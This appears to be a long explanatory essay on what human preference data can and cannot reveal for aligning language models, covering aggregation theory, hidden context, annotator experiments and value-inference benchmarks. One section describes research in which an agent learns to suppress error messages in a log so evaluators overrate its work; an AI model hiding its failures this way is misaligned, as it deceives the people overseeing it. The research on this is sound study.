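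With three options, Borda count can favour the one with the lowest average score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user, who choose between summaries according to their own Bradley-Terry scores. The first type scores short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. Training therefore favours medium summaries, although no type of user strongly prefers them.

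The ranking can also depend on which alternatives the developer happened to collect. In another of their examples, raising one reply's share of the sampled replies from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, no matter how many comparisons the developer gathers. Direct preference optimisation has the same defect.

### What later work relaxes

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, drop the assumption that each user always picks the reply she values more. In their model she prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the value she places on a reply, from 0 to 1, and k measures how decisive users are. This randomness is useful because someone who barely cares picks her favourite less reliably than someone who cares a great deal. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, B now wins most comparisons as long as k is below about 16, so training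 correctly ranks it first. At higher k, A wins again.

Averages still cannot be identified when each user gives only one comparison. The data reveal an average of probabilities, which does not determine the average difference in value because σ is curved. Gölz and colleagues prove that for every method there are cases where the best possible average is roughly k/2 times the average the method achieves, or about five times when k = 10. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats on average, meets this limit. RLHF can do much worse, especially when training also penalises drifting away from the original model. These figures describe worst cases, so they limit what a developer can guarantee but do not measure how the methods usually perform.

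*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) relaxes the limit of one comparison. If a user compares the same two models on the same task many times, her choices reveal how likely she is to prefer one over the other, and from that the difference in their value to her. This works only if she judges afresh each time. Gölz and colleagues allow for a user whose answers are perfectly correlated, so that her second answer would add no information.

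Labels can supply some of the missing information. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) estimates separate scores for each user from a small share of the possible comparisons, if the choices carry user labels and preferences follow regular enough patterns. Shirali and colleagues show that even knowing which two comparisons came from the same annotator allows an approximate correction. Labels can also remove a different error. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's expertise may influence both which prompts and replies enter the data and which replies she prefers, so a model that lacks this variable can mistake its effect for an effect of the replies.

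Comparisons of replies may not show which model is better overall for a user, even when there is only one user and no hidden context. Suppose one model writes better hospital messages and another writes better recipes. Two people could agree on both comparisons and still disagree about which model is better overall, because one cares more about the messages. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a case like this to prove that comparisons of replies cannot always identify the best model from a limited set. It argues for collecting judgments of how much better a reply is, which again raises the question of whether the steps on an annotator's scale are equal.

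Forced choices also hide whether annotators have a preference at all. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% have no preference, with half of them marking each reply. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no statistical method can distinguish such cases using only anonymous choices between two options. Adding a "no preference" option would separate them, though it would not show whether the annotator found the replies equal, on a par or hard to judge.

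### Detecting that context is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to find out where hidden context matters, even if nobody recorded it. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version the spread is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that reply a beats reply b is

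Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the square root equals 1, a lead of 1 wins 84% of comparisons. If it equals 4, the same lead wins only 60%. Training chooses the means and spreads that best predict the choices, so replies on which annotators are inconsistent tend to receive wide spreads.

For a whole dataset, the method calculates

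r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average squared spread).

A low r² suggests that much of the variation in value comes from something other than the replies. To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in one half and the more harmless reply in the other. The version of their method that uses bell curves gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for the two halves combined without labels. A second version, which uses fixed score levels instead, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest for the combined data, but the figures differ so much between versions that r² is more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how much context is missing.

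They then tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its spread lowered the rate to 20.3% with bell curves and 13.4% with fixed levels, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. The improvement came from this cautious scoring, because without it the new models did worse than the standard one, at 30.5% and 32.1%.

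Such caution is also a value judgment. It penalizes replies that people value very differently, which could include the one with information about Pell Grants. The formula also assumes that the two replies' scores vary independently, but an annotator's circumstances usually affect her view of both. A wide spread in scores shows that something is missing, but not what.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

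Annotators can lack information too, particularly when they evaluate an AI agent that runs web searches or commands they can't see. Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the agent's attempts by their expected value under that belief. Standard training then rewards the agent for how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

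"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that, if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't the best must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. The other is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that she underestimates it less. In one example, an agent installing software can stop error messages from appearing in the log. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, training teaches the agent to hide its failures. In another, a successful installation leaves no message, so a sceptical evaluator rewards the agent for filling the log with details she would prefer not to read.

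A developer might try to correct for this by modelling what the evaluator believes. Let B be a table of her beliefs about what happened, given each possible observation, and let G list the true value of each course of events. Her choices depend only on the expected values B × G. If a list G′ satisfies B × G′ = 0, adding it to G changes none of her choices. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of all such lists that the environment allows. They prove that it remains even if the developer knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons.

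In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose she thinks the two cases are equally likely, and her choices show that the outcome is worth 4 to her on average. She may value both cases at 4, or value one at 8 and the other at 0, in either order. All three possibilities fit her choices, but a system that assumed she valued suppression at 8 would learn to suppress error messages.

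The ambiguity is sometimes zero, as in the example of the overfull log. When it is, small errors in the developer's model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators in four settings. Standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity remained. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the analysis to other models of belief and calls a model "complete" when the ambiguity vanishes. The paper still assumes that the developer knows how the evaluator forms her beliefs.

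### Features that the objective omits

A developer may learn correctly how much some things matter and still leave others out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which a person values, and a robot given a proxy for the person's utility that depends on fewer than L of them. Raising any attribute increases the person's utility but also uses more of a limited supply of resources, so eventually the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

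By their first theorem, if the robot reaches a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

This need not leave the person worse off. By the second theorem, her utility is certain to fall below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states with at least that much utility must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can ensure this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

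Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two. If the system starts with a diverse and healthy community, it might pass through these states:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
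|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is useful at first because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the midpoint, it keeps rising while true utility falls. The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being at worst contribute nothing to utility. The theorem's unlimited loss requires attributes whose contribution can fall far below zero.

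The result also depends on competition for resources. If the robot can keep the omitted attributes at their starting values, a suitable proxy and true utility rise together. A person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

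Later work replaces the resource limit with assumptions about the proxy's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount is harmless, because it still ranks them correctly. It also reports that Khalaf and colleagues found conditions under which true quality rises steadily as optimization increases, rises and then falls, falls at once, or falls and then recovers. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), much depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true quality. If extreme errors are rare, the options with the highest scores are still good ones. As these errors become more common, choosing the highest-scoring options becomes useless and then harmful, because it mainly selects those the proxy overrates most. Omitting features from a proxy therefore does not guarantee harm, and a developer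 needs to know how the omitted features vary with the measured ones.

### Which gaps more variables would close

Some of these gaps exist only because nobody recorded a particular variable. Others remain until somebody assumes something about people.

| What the choices leave open | What more data could add | What someone must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply suits this user | Her group or circumstances | That others in the group want similar things |
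| Which reply has the highest average value | Repeated or graded answers from each user | That strengths of preference are comparable between people |
| How the evaluator values what she could not see | A fuller view of what happened | How she forms beliefs about whatever stays hidden |
| How much an omitted feature matters | Measurements of the feature, and choices that involve it | That her choices reflect its importance to her |
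| Whether a choice was a want or a mistake | Further behaviour and statements | What counts as a mistake |

To average users' values, Gölz and colleagues put users on a common scale by assuming they all have the same decisiveness, k. Repeated comparisons measure only k multiplied by the difference in value between two options, so a user who is merely more consistent than others would appear to care more. No number of comparisons can correct this without an assumption about how consistency relates to strength of feeling.

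The last row of the table matters most for the claim that some context is irrecoverable. Suppose the daughter who dreads hospitals, and whose father is dying, sends the short message. Her dread may be part of what she wants, in which case the message serves her, or it may be stopping her from doing what she wants. A complete record of her life would show the dread and where it came from, but someone would still have to judge which description is right. She could say that she wishes she could go, but her statement is itself behaviour, and trusting it is an assumption, although usually a good one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* therefore counts only "reliable" declarations as able to distinguish two worlds.

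This partly supports irrecoverability, since more facts alone do not settle the question. But even her closest friend, who knows far more about her than any database contains, would need some view of when fear distorts a person's choices, so the gap is not specific to data. People often express such views when they write about regret, temptation and courage, so a language model can learn them from text. Its developers still have to assume that what people write about their own wants and mistakes is mostly true.

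## Experiments on the people who supply the judgments

Experimenters can vary what annotators see, or the question they answer, and check whether the judgments change, whereas proofs about preference data take people's choices as given. Many of these experiments concern toxic online comments, because moderation software is trained on annotators' labels and because an experimenter can easily show or hide the conversation a comment came from.

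### Showing annotators the conversation

When Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues wrote *Toxicity Detection* (2020), nobody had published basic figures on how often the surrounding conversation changes a toxicity label. They gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers, with three workers per comment in each group. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the comment before it and the title of the discussion. One of their examples of a comment that is hard to judge alone is "Great argument!", which looks friendly but answers a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid".

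Two studies from 2021 used more material. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini and colleagues had the same group of annotators label about 8,000 tweets twice, three months apart, first without context and then with up to five preceding tweets. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked five new annotators to rate each of 10,000 comments on news articles with the preceding comment shown. Crowd workers had already labelled the same comments without context.

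| Study | Comments | Labels that changed | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia | 5.2% | Towards toxic (9 of 13 changes) |
| Menini and colleagues | About 8,000 tweets | 12% | Away from toxic (81% of changes) |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 on news articles | 5.3% | Away from toxic (scores fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%) |

Nine changes out of 13 would be weak evidence of direction on their own, since a fair coin lands heads at least nine times in 13 tosses about 13% of the time. But Pavlopoulos and colleagues found the same direction in a larger dataset, where annotators labeled 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic with context and 0.6% of another 10,000 without it. On the tweets, however, context cut the share of abusive labels from 18% to 10%, according to *Graphically Speaking* (2025).

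Context probably had opposite effects because the material differed. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed. Those judged harmless in context often used swear words for emphasis in an otherwise neutral conversation. Few of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic to begin with, so annotators who saw the context had more chances to notice sarcasm than to excuse bad language.

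Anuchitanukul and colleagues judged that annotators had needed the context for only 55% of the changed labels. In 31% of cases, the annotators had misjudged the tweet on one of the two occasions, sometimes because the tone of the conversation misled them. In the other 14%, the tweet was unclear with or without context, and the label was arbitrary. One of the researchers made these classifications alone, so they are rough, but they suggest that context mattered for closer to 7% of the tweets than 12%.

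Such percentages understate the importance of context, because most comments in a random sample are plainly harmless and no conversation would change that. Of the 16 Wikipedia comments that annotators called toxic when they saw the conversation, nine had passed as harmless with annotators who saw the comment alone, and moderation is meant to find comments like these. Context can also greatly change how annotators judge a single comment. In an example from Xenos and colleagues, 36.6% of annotators called "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic by itself, and 80% called it toxic as a reply to "Oh Don you are soooo predictable."

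Context helped software less than it helped people. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the preceding comment and found no consistent improvement. The best result came from Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity. Its chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, which was not statistically significant. Xenos and colleagues explain why such tests show so little improvement. Adding the preceding comment reduced Perspective's errors on comments whose human scores had shifted by at least 20 percentage points, but such comments were too rare to affect the overall result.

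Those classifiers are old, but a large language model does not automatically use context well either. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd labels for 1.25 million news comments. Of the comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels made discussions seem to grow more toxic as they went on, although the crowd's labels showed a slight decline. Giving Haiku the preceding comment enlarged this error, though the comparison is a little unfair because the crowd had judged each comment alone. But when people also saw the preceding comment, their labels showed a stronger tendency for toxic comments to draw toxic replies, whereas the same context weakened that tendency in the labels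 from every language model tested.

### Describing an item and judging it

An annotator's answer can also depend on what the question is for. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs and a forum's rules about comments. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and was applied to 2,000 photographs or comments. For each item, 20 people who had not been told about any rule said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a yes for any feature as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

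People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The two procedures should have agreed, because the rules depended only on the features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

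Part of such a gap could come from errors accumulating across features. If people wrongly ticked each absent feature 5% of the time, an item with none of the three would still count as a violation with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But people describing an item also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people judging it did.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the people who read the rule gave different labels simply because they knew more about the situation, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. They told another group what the descriptions were for but did not ask them to judge the rule. For instance, they mentioned dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This group's labels still differed significantly from those of the people who judged the rule, and for meals and dogs the extra information made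 no significant difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. A short calculation shows how this would work. Suppose an annotator has confidence *q* that a dog counts as large, and that wrongly reporting a violation is *c* times as bad as wrongly missing one. Reporting it has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and staying silent has an expected cost of q, so she should report a violation only if

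q > c / (1 + c).

When she is only describing the dog, both errors are equally bad, so c is 1 and she answers yes if she is more than 50% sure. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 75%. An annotator who is 60% sure the dog is large would then say that it is large but that it does not break a rule against large dogs, and neither answer would be a mistake.

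Models trained on the descriptions applied the same harsher standard and reported too many violations. They lost about as much accuracy as if 20 to 40% of their training labels had been randomly corrupted. All the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and Balagopalan and colleagues call for tests on experts and other groups. Even so, a developer who collects factual labels and applies a rule to them afterwards cannot assume the result matches what people would have decided.

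### Answers without settled opinions behind them

The people in these experiments seem to have had a view about each item, but survey researchers have long known that respondents may not have one. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions months later. Some respondents answered almost at random, as if they had no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

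The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whichever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one option over another and then put a higher value on the one they rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because the person is weighing real considerations, even if a different question would have led her to weigh others.

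Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They add two categories: measurement artifacts, which arise from confusion or inattention, and genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable over time and when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. They think that when judgments about values are contested, developers should check whether a person has a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's.

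### Asking the same person again

To find out how often answers fail such checks, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets. One of them, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. There they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then sorted these cases by hand.

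| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

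The counts are weak evidence of how common each category is, because all 44 cases were inconsistent by design and the researchers sorted them using their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They report that every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry was a non-attitude, but the type of content was one of their criteria for classifying a rating that way.

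The test also holds constant only what PRISM recorded. Someone who rated the reply to "Hello" at 10 might have been irritated by an earlier conversation or comparing the reply with a livelier greeting from another chatbot. Either would be a poor reason for the score, but the rating would then reflect the person's attitude to something that the prompt and reply don't show.

By a broader count, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (19.9%) had inconsistent ratings. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, so in many of the others the annotator may have noticed a real difference. The 19.9% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

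In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

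Averaging removes some of these differences and leaves others. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app received average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's average. These prompts may not be quite equivalent, however. The higher-scoring one mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which could sound like an engineering aim. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

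In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of the ratings of these pairs, people scored the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Misreading the scale seems a more likely explanation for this than any moral outlook.

### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

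The paper's most quoted results use a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and harm to children, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size.

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all her ratings. The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. In simulations with panels of five annotators, leaving out the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not solve the problem by recruiting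 different kinds of people.

However, the ratio does not compare two ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who gives 30 to every privacy prompt and 90 to every prompt about harm to children has a ratio of 0. An annotator who reads each prompt closely and, within both themes, gives 30 to the mild ones and 90 to the grave ones has a ratio of about 1. Excluding people with high ratios could therefore remove some of the most discerning annotators along with the careless ones. Such discerning annotators would plausibly also give lower ratings overall, because they would not condemn every prompt on an alarming subject.

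The headline difference of 13 points is between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. In the detailed results, using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how the headline figure of 18.6% follows from these counts.

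Small panels are unstable in any case. If 55% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will have the opposite majority about 41% of the time. Comparing the result with panels that lost the same number of people at random would show how much of the change came from inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. In the conference's listing, they use a milder title, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, and say that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination", a claim the evidence supports well.

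### Whether there is a complete value to miss

Developers who train on annotators' choices tend to assume that a person has a value before anyone asks about it. Critics who say those choices leave out context tend to assume the same. If people form some of their judgments as they answer, there may be no complete earlier value for the record to miss, or for developers to recover by recording more accurately.

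The critic can keep much of the argument. Suppose the woman in the hospital case has never considered phoning her father. When the chatbot suggests it, she forms a preference from her memories of him, her feelings about hospitals and perhaps the way the suggestion is worded. She had those memories before the chatbot spoke, so a record without them still omits what she would use to decide. But the critic has to give up the idea that she already had a preference that a better questionnaire would have extracted.

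Developers have to choose how to question annotators and justify that choice. Balagopalan and colleagues offer one justification when they recommend asking annotators for the same kind of judgment that the system will make. If software will decide whether tenants have broken a rule, annotators should judge whether the rule was broken, because their reluctance to accuse someone is part of that judgment.

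Variation in a person's judgments can carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who chooses reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that developers could reasonably train on it. The Bradley-Terry formula would score A about 1.1 higher than B. But the same 75% could come from a person who firmly prefers A in three situations out of four and firmly prefers B in the fourth. Her changes in preference would then be the most useful part of the data, if someone recorded the situations. The toxicity experiments contain judgments of this kind. An annotator who labelled "Great argument!" as harmless both alone and after the insult would be consistent but would have missed the sarcasm in the second case.

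Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a model of random choice cannot separate such cases from non-attitudes, or from judgments that depend on the wording of a question or the order of the options. Repeating a question under varied conditions helps only after someone has decided which conditions should not affect the answer. That is easy to decide for the order in which two replies appear on a screen, but harder for the reactor prompts, where one person may treat "ignoring alarms" as just a choice of words and another as a sign of what the writer intends to do.

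## Experiments on what models learn from the judgments

A model can learn a pattern from thousands of people's answers even if individuals' answers are unstable. How much it appears to have learned depends on whether it has to predict how people on average judge a case, predict how one particular person judges it, or act in a way that suits that person. Language models predict average judgments well and individual judgments less well, and neither ability guarantees that a model will act well.

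### Predicting the average verdict

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated how appropriate 50 scenarios were on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

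GPT-4.5's estimates were typically 0.68 points from the average and accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios. Each of the 555 participants gave ratings that were farther from the averages overall. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the averages than 99.5% of participants, GPT-5 than 99.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98.0%. Participants had to answer in whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates the same way made little difference.

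The comparison with people favors the models, because the models had to estimate the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose three people rate the appropriateness of reading at a family dinner 2, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so two of them are 3 points away from it, even if all three know exactly what the others think. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard, but they agree that future research should give people and models the same task. Their results show that the models know American norms well, but do not show whether the models know them better than Americans do.

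Even so, this is good evidence that everyday judgments follow a pattern that models can learn from records, as one would expect from the argument from patterns. The models had no first-hand experience of situations such as job interviews. Strimling and colleagues attribute the result to learning from text, but developers had also trained these models on human feedback, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

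One of the largest errors concerned reading in church, which participants rated 6.4 for appropriateness on average and GPT-4.5 estimated at 2.7. The phrase "read in church" doesn't specify the book. The researchers suggest that participants pictured a hymn book or prayer book, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60, so a developer who used one model to check another would miss some mistakes. Other errors were specific to one model. GPT-4.5 underestimated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room by 4.7 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right.

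An average also conceals how people disagree. Someone who wants advice about her own family needs to know more than the average.

### Inferring a value from someone's choices

An assistant that remembers a user's past choices has to work out what those choices have in common. For example, a patient might keep choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment, all of whom happen to be family doctors. Her assistant could conclude that she values explanations or that she likes family doctors, and the two conclusions would lead it to recommend different doctors.

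In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this ambiguity. They chose 11 values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, such as avoiding harm and making amends for past wrongs, and five from Schwartz's theory. They also chose 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address. A model saw 5 to 40 choices by an invented user who always preferred options with one particular value and one particular feature. In one case, the user preferred a legal assistant that avoided harm and gave frequent updates to one that corrected past errors and gave few updates.

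The last question swapped the features. The model had to predict whether the same user would choose an assistant that avoided harm but gave few updates, or one that corrected errors and gave frequent updates. A model that followed the value rather than the feature would predict the first.

The nine models followed the value in 30% of more than 100,000 answers, where random guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tried two other prompts on a smaller sample of questions, one telling the model to go by the user's underlying values and the other asking it to reason step by step.

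| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow values | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |

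Larger models did slightly worse overall. For example, the small Llama 3 followed the value more often than the large one, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than its smaller version.

A score below 50% looks like a failure to learn from the evidence, but the evidence in the prompt could not settle the question. Let V be the hypothesis that the user follows the value and F the hypothesis that she follows the feature. Every example fits both equally well, so by Bayes' rule

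P(V given the examples) / P(F given the examples) = P(V) / P(F).

The examples don't change the odds of one explanation over another, whether there are five or forty. This would explain why the rates barely changed with the number of examples (31%, 30% and 30%). The benchmark measures which explanation a model favours before it is given any examples that could distinguish between them.

Favouring the feature may sometimes be reasonable. Lawyers differ in how often they want to be interrupted, but hardly any object to avoiding harm or correcting errors. The researchers also chose features on which they expected people to be evenly divided, so a user's consistent preference for one tells us something about that user. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model should not always predict the choice that matches the value. Their strongest evidence of a real weakness comes from the prompt that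 told models to follow underlying values. Although this prompt made clear which answer the researchers wanted, the models still followed the value only 33% of the time.

In one check on the dataset, 20 people were told which value a user preferred and then predicted her choice between two options. They picked the option with that value 91% of the time, and language models given the same information did so 95% of the time. The models could therefore apply a value when somebody named it, but they had difficulty inferring it from choices. People might not do much better at inferring it, but nobody gave them that task.

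The experiment also put the examples in the prompt, so it did not change the models themselves. It applies directly to assistants that read a user's history before answering, but only indirectly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. All nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 30% figure may not describe models in use in late 2026.

### Whether a richer record helps

If missing context limits a model's predictions about a person, more context should improve them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,052 American adults. The original paper used GPT-4o for the simulations, and a later revision repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The results below are from Claude Opus 5.5.

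Each participant spent about two hours talking to an automated interviewer, which asked set questions and followed up on the answers. It began with "Tell me the story of your life" and asked participants to include their childhood, family and relationships. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then filled in surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later, so the researchers could see how often people gave the same answers.

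For each person, the researchers varied the information they gave Claude and asked it to answer as that person would. The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey covering politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. Whenever the researchers gave Claude survey answers, they removed the one it had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
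|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts gave the model almost no advantage over assuming that everyone thinks alike. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the score for that assumption and the rate at which people agreed with themselves ((72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67). This is direct evidence for the claim of relevance, because the thinner records omitted information that changed the correct answer. It also counts against the broadest form of the claim of irrecoverability, because a conversation supplied much of the missing information.

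Researchers often report such results as a fraction of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. By that measure the best simulation scores 92%, but a method that ignores individuals and gives everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The score can also exceed 100%, because a model can predict a person's answers correctly more often than she repeats them. Someone who says yes 80% of the time and no 20% repeats her previous answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time.

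Some of the questions concern facts about a person's life rather than her values. For instance, the model can infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The researchers estimated that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and contained enough information to infer it for about four in ten. The researchers had already removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

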